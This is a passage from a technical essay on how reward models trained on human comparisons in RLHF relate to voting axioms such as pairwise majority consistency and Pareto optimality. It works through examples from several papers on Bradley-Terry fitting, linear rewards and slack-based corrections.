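Repeating questions helps identify persistent disagreement, since members of permanent camps answer the same way each time. In the model, persistent disagreement equals twice the difference between how often different annotators disagree and how often an annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer. An option to abstain reveals the hidden ties, so identifying both quantities takes both repeated questions and the option to abstain. The formula assumes that annotators do not simply remember their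 first answer, and the supporting experiments use only synthetic data. To diagnose one pair with 95% confidence when both quantities are at least 0.1 from their cut-offs, the paper's guarantee calls for about 15,300 repeated questions, 61,300 single answers and 960 answers with an option to abstain. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the simulations needed far fewer. Even so, estimating averages over many pairs would be more realistic than diagnosing each one.

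If annotators can declare ties, the loss must be able to use them. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the binary Bradley-Terry model handles frequent ties poorly and proposes a version that includes them.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that asking each person two different comparisons can reveal more than repeating the same one. It assumes that each voter's utility is linear in a response's features and that all voters' weight vectors have length one. One comparison per voter, over enough different pairs, identifies the average weight vector and hence the response with the highest average utility, but not how far utilities spread around that average. Two comparisons per voter identify the entire distribution of weights.

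Suppose one population is evenly divided over whether responses should be long or short, and another over whether they should be formal or casual. Neither cares about the other feature. The developer asks each person to choose between a long formal response and a short casual one, then between a long casual response and a short formal one. Each question splits both populations evenly. But everyone in the first population picks the long response twice or the short response twice, while everyone in the second picks one long and one short. From this pattern, the developer can tell that two responses differing only in length would divide the first population and leave the second indifferent. The developer must link each person's two choices to see this, but doesn't need their names.

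A developer who knows the distribution can penalise inequality, for example by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from average utility. Ge and colleagues also prove that asking each voter one graded question, which records only whether a preference exceeds a set strength, is enough to identify the distribution for almost every choice of that strength.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, reach a similar result for annotators with Bradley-Terry noise by asking each person to pick the best of three responses. Suppose half the population gains three points of reward for each step up in length, and the other half loses three. Given any two of a short, a medium and a long answer, this population splits evenly, as an indifferent one would. Given all three, it picks the medium answer about 5% of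 the time, whereas an indifferent population would do so a third of the time.

Both results depend on the linear model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states that anonymous preferences cannot reveal even the average reward. Suppose 90% of people prefer a to b by 0.22 points and 10% prefer b by 10 points. With BT noise, each option wins about half the comparisons, but b's average reward is 0.8 points higher. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem partly by giving every voter's weights the same length, which limits how much more one person can care than another. The comparisons cannot confirm this substantive assumption about people.

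Dai and Fleisig are right that a ban on equal scores makes little sense for a reward model. Resolvability still makes sense as a requirement that the comparisons determine the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt, so that the penalty for moving away from the base model can select one policy. If each response has a separate score, a developer can check this before training by drawing each prompt's comparisons as arrows between responses. If the check fails, a penalty on scores or a shared network will still produce an answer, but that answer will depend only partly on the annotators' judgements.

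## Majority when no single winner is chosen

Majority, the other axiom that Dai and Fleisig consider untranslatable, has close relatives that do not depend on first places. Restated for rewards, the family is:

- Majority criterion: if more than half of the voters rank one response first, that response must get the highest reward.
- Condorcet consistency: if one response beats every other response by majority, it must get the highest reward.
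- Pairwise majority consistency (PMC): if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards must follow that ranking from top to bottom.

A response that most voters rank first beats every other response by majority, so Condorcet consistency implies the majority criterion. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* describes PMC as an extension of Condorcet consistency to rankings, but neither axiom implies the other. Suppose one response beats all others, and three of the others beat one another in a cycle. No ranking agrees with every majority, so PMC requires nothing, but Condorcet consistency still requires the winner to be ranked first. A rule that puts the Condorcet winner first and orders the rest by Borda score is Condorcet-consistent but can violate PMC in the lower places. With only three responses and no ties, the two responses below a Condorcet winner can't form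 a cycle, so PMC implies both Condorcet consistency and the majority criterion.

### Why the majority criterion stops applying

To apply the majority criterion, a developer has to know each voter's favourite response. An InstructGPT contractor ranked at most nine responses to a prompt, and the best of those may not be the best response the model could write. Some voters have no favourite, because they always prefer an answer with one more example, so any response could be improved.

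A majority favourite also becomes less likely as the set of responses grows. If there are only two responses, a and b, and 60% of people prefer a, then a has a majority of first places. If we add a near-copy of a that half of a's supporters like slightly better, the first places split 30% for a, 30% for the copy and 40% for b. No response now has a majority of first places, although a still beats b by 60 to 40. A language model can produce countless near-copies of any answer, so hardly any exact wording will be the favourite of most people. When no response is, every reward model trivially satisfies the criterion.

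Even with three responses, pooled comparisons may not reveal whether the criterion applies. In one group of five voters, two rank the responses a > b > c, and the other three rank them a > c > b, b > c > a and c > b > a, respectively. In a second group of five, two voters rank them b > a > c, two rank them c > a > b, and one ranks them a > b > c. In both groups, a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, each by 3 to 2, so the comparisons are identical if they don't record who made them. But three voters, a majority, rank a first in the first group, and only one does in the second.

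Condorcet consistency and PMC avoid this problem because they need only the majority's choice on each pair, and different people can judge different pairs. Both axioms require response a to be ranked first in both groups. Adding a response doesn't change how people compare a with b, so a developer can state PMC for any finite set of responses, such as the nine in a labelling task. No amount of data could show that one response beats every other possible response. Dai and Fleisig instead state their version of Condorcet consistency in terms of expectations.

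### How Bradley-Terry fitting overrides a majority

In the earlier profile with five voters and three colours, BT reward modelling fails all three axioms. Blue is the majority's favourite and the Condorcet winner, and the ranking blue, red, green agrees with every majority, but red gets the highest fitted reward.

Developers often judge reward models by how many comparisons they predict correctly, and the majority ranking does better on that measure. The order blue, red, green predicts 73.3% of these voters' choices, while the fitted order red, blue, green predicts 66.7%. BT training produces the less accurate order because of the comparisons with green. Red wins all of its comparisons with green and blue wins only 60%, but any rewards that put blue above red imply that blue beats green more often than red does. The loss penalises that mismatch more than it penalises putting red and blue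 in the wrong order.

*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) extends the problem beyond the BT model to other random utility models. In these models, each alternative has a utility, and the chance that one beats another is a function F of the difference between their utilities. F is logistic in the BT model and the normal cumulative distribution function in the Thurstone-Mosteller model. The paper proves that maximum-likelihood fitting violates PMC on some dataset whenever F is differentiable, strictly increasing and strictly log-concave. Both models meet these conditions, so replacing BT with Thurstone-Mosteller doesn't prevent the violation.

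In their example, a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is a, b, c, but the BT fit gives b the highest utility, at 0.316, against 0 for a and −1.256 for c. Each extra win over c raises b's utility relative to both c and a, even though a is not in those comparisons. The utilities of a and b are equal when b beats c by 4 to 1, and any further win over c puts b ahead.

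The example has eleven comparisons of b with c and only five of each other pair, but the BT fit would still rank b first if the counts were equal, because it would then rank by total wins. If annotators judged every pair 110 times and split in the same proportions, b would win 144 comparisons and a would win 132. By contrast, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* claims that the results of Noothigattu and colleagues depend strongly on differences in the number of comparisons per pair, and *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* likewise says that the counterexample relies on them.

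The exact condition is simple when all pairs have equal counts. Let m(a, b) be the share of comparisons with b that a wins, minus the share that b wins. If a beats both b and c by majority, and b beats c, then b overtakes a in the BT fit when

m(b, c) > 2m(a, b) + m(a, c).

In the colour example, the unanimous margin of red over green is 1, which exceeds the right-hand side of 0.6. Strong enough agreement about the two lower alternatives can therefore outweigh a narrow majority for the top one.

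Noothigattu and colleagues sampled uniformly from all datasets on three alternatives in which the majorities form a ranking. BT violated PMC in 16.6% of cases and Thurstone-Mosteller in 17.8%. With equal counts, the condition above gives an exact BT rate of one in six. Half of the violations put the wrong alternative first, and the other half swap the two lower places. Real preferences are not uniformly distributed, so these rates don't estimate how often deployed reward models violate PMC.

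Unequal comparison counts can also cause violations. Suppose a wins 60% of comparisons with b and 60% with c, and b wins 75% with c. With equal counts, the Bradley-Terry fit follows the majority ranking. If the developer compares b with c more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks b above a, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

With enough data, these conflicts don't arise if choices follow the BT model. A response then wins more than half of its comparisons with another exactly when its reward is higher, so the true rewards match the majority ranking. PMC and BT training can disagree in the long run only when no single reward function explains people's choices.

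### Why no reward can respect a cycle

Majority preferences do not always form a ranking. If three voters rank three responses as a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b, then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Each voter is consistent, but the majority preferences are circular, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

A reward that matched all three majorities would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which would make r(a) greater than itself. This is true of any model that gives each response one number, including linear functions and deep networks. A reward can match two of the majorities and contradict the third, or it can give all three responses the same score, as the BT fit does here.

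Neither outcome violates PMC or Condorcet consistency, because neither axiom applies when there is no majority ranking and no Condorcet winner. Cycles instead rule out the stronger requirement that the reward agree with every majority on every profile.

PMC applies less often to long lists of responses, because a cycle anywhere in the list means that no ranking agrees with every majority. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* cites a result that, even with only three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Any such probability depends on the assumed distribution of preferences, and annotators who share most of their standards should produce fewer cycles than random rankings would. Condorcet consistency applies more often than PMC, because it still applies when one response beats all the others and the cycle is among the rest.

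### One annotator per pair

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* examines why RLHF works well in practice if it fails these axioms, and attributes this to how developers collect labels. The paper assumes that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses to a prompt, though different annotators may judge different pairs. The recorded choices may form a cycle, even if one person made them all. The paper proves that BT reward modelling satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency when each pair has a single annotator.

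This happens because every recorded win rate is now 0 or 1, as with majority-vote labels, so the reward model ranks by Copeland score. If the labels agree with a ranking of m responses, the response in place k beats exactly the m − k responses below it, so rewards decrease down the ranking. A Condorcet winner gets the highest reward because it has m − 1 wins, while every other response has lost to it and so has at most m − 2.

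The published proof sets the derivatives of the loss to zero, but the loss has no finite minimum when such data contain a Condorcet winner. The penalty on large scores described earlier closes this gap without changing the order.

For data with several annotators per pair, the paper proposes the loss

L(r) = −Σ 1[P(y ≻ z) > 1/2] · log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs and the indicator 1[·] equals 1 if most annotators prefer y to z, and 0 otherwise. This writes majority-vote labelling into the loss itself, and the same counting argument applies. With one annotator per pair, it is identical to the ordinary loss. The paper names the need for many more annotators and labels as the proposal's main limitation.

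The difficulty with the theorem is whose majority it protects. With one label per pair, the majority on each pair is a single person. Suppose the developer draws one of the five colour voters at random for each pair, independently. Everyone prefers red to green, so only two labels can vary:

| Red against blue | Blue against green | Chance | Order of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue wins | Blue wins | 36% | Blue, red, green |
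| Blue wins | Green wins | 24% | All equal (a cycle) |
| Red wins | Blue wins | 24% | Red, blue, green |
| Red wins | Green wins | 16% | Red, green, blue |

In every row, the reward model is consistent with the recorded labels in the way the theorem guarantees. But blue, the Condorcet winner among the five voters, comes first in 36% of cases, while red comes first in 40%. If one randomly chosen voter labels all three pairs, the rewards match that voter's ranking, and blue comes first 60% of the time. A network trained on many similar prompts might behave differently from both cases. To the extent that its shared parameters pool the labels across prompts, the win rates return to those of the whole population, and red comes first again.

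The assumption fits some datasets better than others. In many public datasets each prompt has only two responses, so PMC requires only that the chosen one score higher. InstructGPT's contractors ranked several responses at once, so one person supplied every pair among them. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* allows for cycles in such data on the grounds that no known rule requires contractors to give a strict ranking. If they do give one, no cycle can occur, and the theorem shows only that a reward model can reproduce a ranking someone gave it. At least some responses must have had more than one judge, since OpenAI reported how often its contractors agreed.

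The paper calls RLHF's compliance with the two axioms "largely incidental", a result of the cost of asking several people about the same pair. That compliance is an incomplete explanation of RLHF's success, because the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure whether reward models that satisfy PMC produce better assistants than those that don't.

### Whether majorities should bind

The first argument for PMC is that it gives every voter equal weight. Between any two responses, following the majority leaves the fewest people with the one they like less. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method for choosing between two alternatives that treats voters alike, treats the alternatives alike and responds to changes of mind, so that one voter's switch can break a tie. A developer who ranks red above blue has to justify overruling three of the five voters by pointing to what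 people think about green.

Overriding a majority in this way would be hard to defend where the stakes are high. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project in which online workers chose which of two kidney patients should receive a transplant. The researchers pooled the answers in one BT model and used the resulting ranking to help a kidney exchange algorithm set priorities. If that ranking put one type of patient above another when most workers who compared the two had chosen the second, a strong consensus about a third type would be a poor justification.

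But equal weight confers legitimacy only if the right people are voting. Crowd workers and a company's contractors are not the public, and nobody appointed them to represent it. PMC can preserve whatever authority a group of voters has, but a reward model that accurately reflects the preferences of 40 contractors has no more authority than they do.

PMC ignores how strongly people feel, but this is a better argument for collecting different data, such as ratings of how much a response matters to someone, than for preferring BT training to PMC. Noothigattu and colleagues present the failure of PMC as a trade-off, in which the model fits a strong preference but overrides a majority elsewhere, and they don't regard their counterexamples as pathological. But when pooled comparisons favour b over c by 10 to 1, the "strong preference" may only mean that nearly everyone agrees, and each person may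 care very little. With only two responses to choose between, BT training also follows the majority, however much the minority stands to lose.

Persistent minorities raise a more serious problem. A language model might always give the majority's choice on 10,000 prompts, each with two possible responses and a 60 to 40 split. If the camps form at random for each prompt, everyone gets their preferred response about 6,000 times. If the same 60% make up the majority every time, the other 40% never get the response they prefer. Anonymous comparisons look the same in both cases, and an axiom that applies to one prompt at a time cannot distinguish the two cases.

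PMC constrains only the order of the rewards, so it does not itself require the model to ignore the minority. Training multiplies each response's probability by exp(β r), so a larger β means stronger optimisation, not a heavier penalty for leaving the base model. With a uniform base model and a 60 to 40 split, the trained model gives the majority's response 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 10. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* favours the 60 to 40 policy as fairer than always giving the majority's choice, because members of the majority get their preferred response 60% of the time and members of the minority 40%. Averaged over all users, however, this policy gives the preferred response 52% of the time, compared with 60% when the model always gives the majority's choice.

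For matters of taste, a developer can often avoid this trade-off. A model that learns or asks what each user prefers can give short answers to those who want them and long answers to those who don't. The majority has no good claim to decide how another person's poem should sound. At most, its preference is a sensible default for users the model knows nothing about.

Other judgements affect people outside the conversation. If whether a model helps find a stranger's home address depended on each user's preferences, the user alone would decide how much risk the stranger faces. The developer needs a common rule for such cases, and the argument from equal weight is strongest here. But a majority can still wrong a minority. Jokes that degrade a small ethnic group are unacceptable even if most annotators enjoy them, so some limits have to hold regardless of the vote.

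On questions of fact, a majority vote is evidence of the right answer but doesn't settle it. Condorcet suggested treating votes as noisy estimates of a correct ranking. If 101 annotators judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. That advantage disappears if the annotators share a misconception, because they then make the same mistake.

Dai and Fleisig are therefore right about the axiom they name, because a requirement about most voters' first choice almost never applies when the possible responses are unlimited. PMC, however, has a definite meaning for any finite set of responses, and BT training demonstrably violates it. Noothigattu and colleagues consider PMC less universally desirable than respect for unanimous preferences, and a developer may have good reasons to reject it for a particular use. Those reasons concern whose preferences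 should prevail, and they would apply equally if the system had to choose a single winner.

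## Unanimity and majority when the reward must generalise

The results on Borda scores and majorities assumed that training can set each response's score without changing any other. But a reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it computes their scores from features they share with responses in its training data. When scores can be set independently, BT training ranks responses by Borda score and therefore respects every unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that BT training can reverse a unanimous preference when the reward has to be linear in the features.

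### Linear rewards and the rankings they allow

The paper's model, linear social choice, describes each response c by a vector x_c of d numbers, its features. A reward is a weighted sum of these features,

r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d,

and training chooses the weights θ. Every voter also ranks responses by a weighted sum, using weights of their own that the developer never sees. The model fits a system in which a frozen network turns each prompt and response into features and training adjusts only a final linear layer.

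A ranking is feasible if some θ produces it without ties. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives a minimal example with one feature and three responses, whose feature values are 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward ranks them 2, 1, 0 if the weight is positive and 0, 1, 2 if it is negative, so only two of the six possible rankings are feasible, and neither puts the middle response first. With two features, each pair of responses changes order twice as θ turns through a full circle, so m responses allow at most m(m − 1) rankings. For ten responses, at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are feasible.

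More features loosen the restriction. Every ranking is feasible if there are at most d + 1 responses and no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. A few responses to a single prompt usually meet this condition, but the same θ applies to the whole dataset, where responses normally far outnumber features.

A linear reward cannot always reproduce the majority ranking. Suppose that six responses each have a value of 1 or −1 on one of three features and 0 on the others, and a seventh has 1/4 on all three. Each of three voters ranks a different response first and the seventh second, so the seventh beats those three responses by 2 to 1 and the remaining three unanimously. No linear reward can rank the seventh first, because its reward is a quarter of the sum of the three feature weights, and one of the other six always receives the largest weight in absolute value, which is greater.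 PMC therefore applies only when the majority ranking is feasible, meaning that some linear reward produces it. Pareto optimality (PO), which requires respecting unanimous preferences, does not need this restriction, because every voter's own ranking is feasible and agrees with all unanimous preferences.

### How BT training reverses a unanimous preference

The theorem covers many losses besides BT. Let ℓ(t) be the loss on a comparison in which the rejected response's reward exceeds the chosen one's by t. Suppose ℓ takes some value below ℓ(0) and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. Then minimising this loss over linear rewards violates both PO and PMC on some profile.

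The proof uses two groups of voters and six responses, namely a, b and c and a near-copy of each. Here is one instance, with two thirds of the voters in the larger group:

| Response | Features | Place in larger group's ranking | Place in smaller group's ranking | BT reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 1 | 6 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
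| c | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 5 | 1 | −0.04 |

The groups disagree about every pair except c′ and c. Everyone prefers c′ to c, but c gets the higher reward. The larger group's ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, so PMC fails as well.

We can see why by first fitting the reward to a, b and c alone. Each pair splits two to one, so the loss is lowest when the reward gap between a and b, θ₁, equals the gap between b and c, θ₁ + θ₂. The best θ₂ is therefore zero, so the reward ignores the second feature, and the fitted weights are about (0.47, 0).

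Adding the copies turns each pair of originals into four nearly identical comparisons, so the weights move only slightly, to about (0.42, 0.09). c′ has slightly less of the first feature than c and slightly more of the second, and the increase is half the size of the decrease. The smaller group prefers c′ because it dislikes the first feature. The larger group likes both features but also prefers c′, because it cares much more about the second. The fitted reward gives the second feature little weight, so it scores c′ below c.

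The published proof contains an error here. It uses the weights (1, 1) for the larger group's ranking, but they give c′ a reward of −0.05, which places it below c. In the paper's notation, c′ is at (−ε, δε) with δ < 1, so its reward under these weights is −(1 − δ)ε. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* reports that the proof uses an incorrect vector and that the result holds once this is corrected. The weights (1, 2/δ) work. In the table, δ is 0.5, so the weights are (1, 4) and the six rewards, from top to bottom, are 6, 5.9, 5, 4.9, 0 and 0.1. Both groups' rankings are therefore feasible, as the model requires, and the theorem still holds.

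The gap of 0.04 between the two near-copies is small, but under a linear reward the error grows in proportion to distance in the same direction. An unseen response at (−1, 0.5) lies in the same direction from c as c′ does, but ten times as far away. Both groups prefer it to c by ten times as much as they prefer c′ to c, yet the fitted reward puts it 0.38 points below c. At β = 10, training would divide its odds relative to c by about 44.

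### Why some comparisons count for more

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* explains the failure with an even simpler example, which has only one voter and so no disagreement. Suppose the voter's weights are (0.2, 1) and the responses are a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.05, 0.05). The voter's scores are 0.2, 0 and 0.04, so the ranking is a, c, b. If θ can grow without limit, multiplying the voter's weights by ever larger numbers drives the BT loss to zero and gives the right ranking.

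If θ must have length one, the best choice is about (1.00, 0.02), which ranks b above c. Its loss is 1.33, compared with 1.89 for the voter's own direction scaled to length one. Response a is far from b and c along the first feature, so putting weight on that feature greatly widens the reward gaps between a and each of them. Responses b and c are close together, so ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss.

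The paper likens the length of θ to a budget, which training allocates mainly according to long differences between responses and directions that appear often in the data. When two people disagree about a pair, the loss contains a term for each side, so a large reward gap in either direction increases the loss. This limits the length of θ even without an explicit constraint. Any explicit penalty on large weights adds to the effect, so a strong enough penalty can make a reward model misrank responses even with a single, perfectly consistent annotator.

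### Richer reward functions

Making the reward more flexible does not guarantee PO or PMC. The same paper keeps the voters linear and lets the reward be any polynomial up to a fixed degree. For every degree, minimising the BT loss still violates both axioms on some dataset with two features and three voters.

The degree-one case of the construction needs only four responses. Two voters care only about the first feature, and the third cares only about the second feature. The responses lie at about (0, 0), (0.001, 0.001), (1.52, −2.04) and (1.88, −2.75). All three voters prefer the second response to the first because it has more of both features. Yet both fitted weights are close to −1, so the reward ranks the second response last. Among the other three responses, those with more of the first feature have much less of the second. Fitting the vote shares requires rewards of about 0, 0.52 and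 0.87 for the first, third and fourth responses, and a linear reward gives those values only if both weights are about −1.

A polynomial of higher degree can fit the same scores in more ways, so the proof adds responses until only this fit is possible. It needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, or eight for degree two and 112 for degree ten.

The second impossibility result concerns small neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. With any number of units from two upwards, PO can fail under some finite limit on the size of the network's parameters. The construction uses 27 responses for two units and 1,683 for ten.

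The proofs fix the reward class first and then build a dataset on which it fails, whereas a developer already has a dataset and can pick a larger network. A network large enough to give every response in the data its own score can recover the Borda ranking on those responses, which preserves unanimous preferences among them. The paper conjectures that its results extend to networks of any fixed depth and to transformers of fixed architecture.

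### Unanimity over comparisons nobody made

A network that respects every unanimous preference in the training data may still violate unanimous preferences among new responses. If voters are linear, we can state this wider requirement exactly. A voter with weights v prefers y to z exactly when ⟨v, x⟩ > 0, where x = y − z, so the preference depends only on the direction of x. A voter who likes two directions also likes every mixture of them. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* therefore defines PO over the whole feature space. If every voter has ⟨v_i, x⟩ > 0 for some direction x, the reward's weights θ must satisfy ⟨θ, x⟩ > 0, whether or not the data contain a comparison in that direction.

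If the voters agree on at least one direction, θ satisfies this definition exactly when it is a weighted sum of the voters' vectors with no negative coefficients and at least one positive coefficient. In the six-response example, the voters' vectors are (1, 4) and (−1, 0), and the fitted weights (0.42, 0.09) are about 0.02 times the first plus −0.40 times the second. The negative coefficient means that the reward works against the smaller group, which makes it reverse preferences that both groups share.

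The paper's positive result keeps the training method but assumes different data, in which comparisons cover all directions uniformly and every difference has the same length. If at least two voters have different directions, every minimiser of the BT loss then satisfies PO over the whole space. Because the data are symmetric, each voter's loss for a θ of fixed length depends only on the angle between θ and that voter's vector, and it falls as the angle shrinks. If θ got a unanimously preferred direction wrong, turning it towards that direction without changing its length would reduce its angle to every voter's vector and lower every voter's loss, so θ could not have been a minimiser.

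Even with uniform directions, PO can fail if the differences are systematically longer in some directions than in others. A developer can easily fix this by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss, which leaves linear voters' choices unchanged. Making the directions uniform is harder, because developers compare responses that a language model happened to produce, and these differ in some respects much more often than in others. The number of comparisons needed to come close to every direction also grows exponentially with the number of features. The paper suggests reweighting existing comparisons or collecting new ones where coverage is thin, and leaves the required sample sizes to later work.

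Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) fails even with ideal data, but here the axiom itself is doubtful. Suppose 51% of voters share one vector and 49% share another. The first group is the majority on every possible comparison, so PMC requires θ to point in that group's direction. If two voters in a hundred change sides, θ has to jump to the other group's direction. The Bradley-Terry fit with uniform data moves gradually between the two directions and points halfway at an even split. PMC is already demanding over a finite list of responses, and over a whole feature space it rules out any compromise between two groups.

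### Principles as voters

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* argues that the linear model and PO are more realistic if the voters are written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a written list of principles guides comparisons between responses. Each principle can count as a voter that prefers, for example, the more helpful response or the less toxic one.

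One reason is that a single concept such as toxicity may correspond roughly to a direction in a network's internal features (the linear representation hypothesis), while a person's whole taste in responses is much less likely to. The other reason is that three principles agree about a pair of responses far more often than hundreds of people do.

PO also has a stronger justification in this setting. If a reward prefers a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful, none of the principles the developer chose supports that preference, so it is a defect. The four-response example above is such a case if the two features are helpfulness and harmlessness and the developer counts helpfulness twice. PMC suits principles poorly, because if helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness each had one vote, the first two would overrule the third however dangerous the response was. The argument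 from equal weight doesn't apply to principles, since they don't have equal claims in the way that people do.

A person or a model still has to apply the principles, for example by judging which response is more honest. Unanimity across three principles may therefore come from one judge making the same mistake three times.

### Why majority labels are not enough

Training on majority-vote labels also satisfies PMC in the linear model. If the majority ranking is feasible, some θ agrees with all the labels, and scaling that θ up brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Any other ranking disagrees with at least one label, so its loss is at least ℓ(0), which is 0.69 for BT. Majority labels therefore put c′ above c in the six-response example.

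Pareto optimality (PO) can still fail when the majority ranking is infeasible or does not exist. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that every rule for linear rewards that depends only on which response wins each pairwise majority vote violates PO on some profile. In ordinary voting, Copeland's rule uses the same information but satisfies PO.

The proof uses five voters, four features and nine responses. Eight responses have 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 elsewhere, and the ninth, c*, has 1/5 on all four. Response c* beats every other response by majority, but no linear reward can rank it first, for the same reason as in the earlier example with 1/4. Any rule must therefore put some other response y above c*.

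Every ballot in the proof ranks one of the four positive responses first and c* second. For any y the rule chooses, there are five such ballots that produce the same majorities but never rank y first. All five voters then prefer c* to y, so the rule violates PO. It cannot avoid this because it treats a 3-to-2 majority the same as a unanimous one.

The paper's own rule therefore keeps a separate record of unanimous preferences. Its name is leximax Copeland subject to PO, and it works as follows:

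1. List every pair on which all voters agree, and compute each response's Copeland score, the number of rivals it beats by majority.
2. Go through the responses from the highest Copeland score down. For each one, check whether some θ ranks it first and respects every unanimous pair. Put the first response that passes at the top.
3. Keep that response in first place and repeat the check for second place, then for third, until every response has a place.
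4. Return a θ that produces the finished ranking.

Each check solves a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, to find a θ with r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 for every pair whose order is already settled. On the six responses, the Copeland scores of a, a′, b, b′, c′ and c are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Some θ produces this order, so the rule returns it. When the majority's favourite can't come first, as with c*, the rule instead ranks first the next response that can go there without overriding a unanimous preference.

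The rule satisfies PO, PMC, the majority criterion and winner monotonicity. Winner monotonicity means that if the rule's top-ranked response moves up on someone's ballot, it stays on top. The rule fails separability, which requires that if two groups' votes separately produce the same ranking, their combined votes produce it too. The Kemeny rule, restricted to feasible rankings, satisfies PMC and separability but fails PO. Adding PO as a constraint makes it fail separability. Linear rewards thus create conflicts between axioms that some rules can satisfy together when every ranking is available.

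Leximax Copeland has a larger drawback as a method for training language models, because it chooses the order of the responses but leaves the differences between their rewards to convention. With the six responses, the weights (10, 40) meet every constraint and put response a one point above a′ and 60 points above c. Doubling the weights also meets every constraint, but produces a much more concentrated policy at any given β. Applying the rule also requires knowing which preferences are unanimous, and a sample can't establish that. If all of 100 randomly chosen annotators agree, up to about 3% of the population could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level.

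### Meeting the axioms with slack

Leximax Copeland relies on every voter being linear. If all voters prefer the middle one of three responses on a line, no θ can respect them and the rule returns nothing. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy) drops the assumption and gives each response a private correction, or slack:

r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c.

With the three responses at 0, 1 and 2 and a weight of 1, a slack of 1.001 on the middle response lifts it to the top. Slack alone could produce any ranking, so the method looks for the smallest total. It minimises Σ|ε_c| subject to

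⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ + ε_a − ε_b ≥ η

for every pair in which all voters or a majority prefer a to b, with every weight between −1 and 1. Here η is a small margin that the developer chooses.

Majority cycles would make these constraints contradictory. The method therefore sorts the responses by how many majority votes they lose and drops every majority preference that contradicts that order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because a response that everyone prefers to another always loses fewer majority votes than the other. A Condorcet winner loses none, so the method also keeps all of that response's constraints. The corrected rewards satisfy PO, PMC and Condorcet consistency on every profile. Finding them takes one linear program, whereas leximax Copeland may need about two million for 2,000 responses.

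For m responses and a margin η, the smallest total slack is at most η⌊m²/4⌋, and some profiles need at least half of that. Total slack therefore stays below a constant if η shrinks in proportion to 1/m². This guarantee is weaker than it looks because the developer can make any total small by setting a small η. It is more informative to compare the smallest total slack with the slack needed when θ is zero and the features have no effect.

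The slack also corrects only particular responses. An unseen response has features but no correction, so only θ generalises, and the θ with the least slack can rank badly. The paper gives an example with one voter and four responses at −3, −2, −1 and 60. Minimising slack produces a small negative weight, which without the corrections gets four of the six pairs wrong, whereas any positive weight gets only two wrong. A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty of λ for each unit by which θ alone falls short of the margin on a pair. A higher λ tends to reduce the number of pairs that θ reverses but increase the slack. Total slack can't exceed (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋, where Δ is the greatest distance between the features of two responses in a constrained pair.

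The paper tests both versions on the *Habermas Machine* deliberation dataset, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 such groups, giving 2,000 statements with 768 features from a fixed text encoder. The table shows how many of the constrained pairs each method's θ reversed, without any help from slack:

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
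|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Least slack plus charge λ | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The paper describes the improvement over linear BT as a 16.12% reduction. This is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, from 17.51% to 1.39%, or a relative reduction of about 92%.

These violations are on the same pairs that the programs were built to satisfy. The trials had at most 3,000 pairs for 768 weights, or about four per weight, so a linear reward could fit many of them without learning anything that applies to new statements. BT training, by contrast, fits the share of votes on each pair, and a 3-to-2 split has little influence on the fit, which may be why most of its reversals are on pairs without full agreement. A test on statements outside the training data would be much more informative.

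The total slack, 0.002 at η = 0.00001, is more encouraging. With θ set to zero, slack alone would have to separate the four statements in each group by η, which would take a total of 0.02. The features therefore reduce the slack needed by about nine tenths. The theoretical failure of PO under linear BT also occurs in real preferences, but on only about one unanimous pair in 45.

### Trained features

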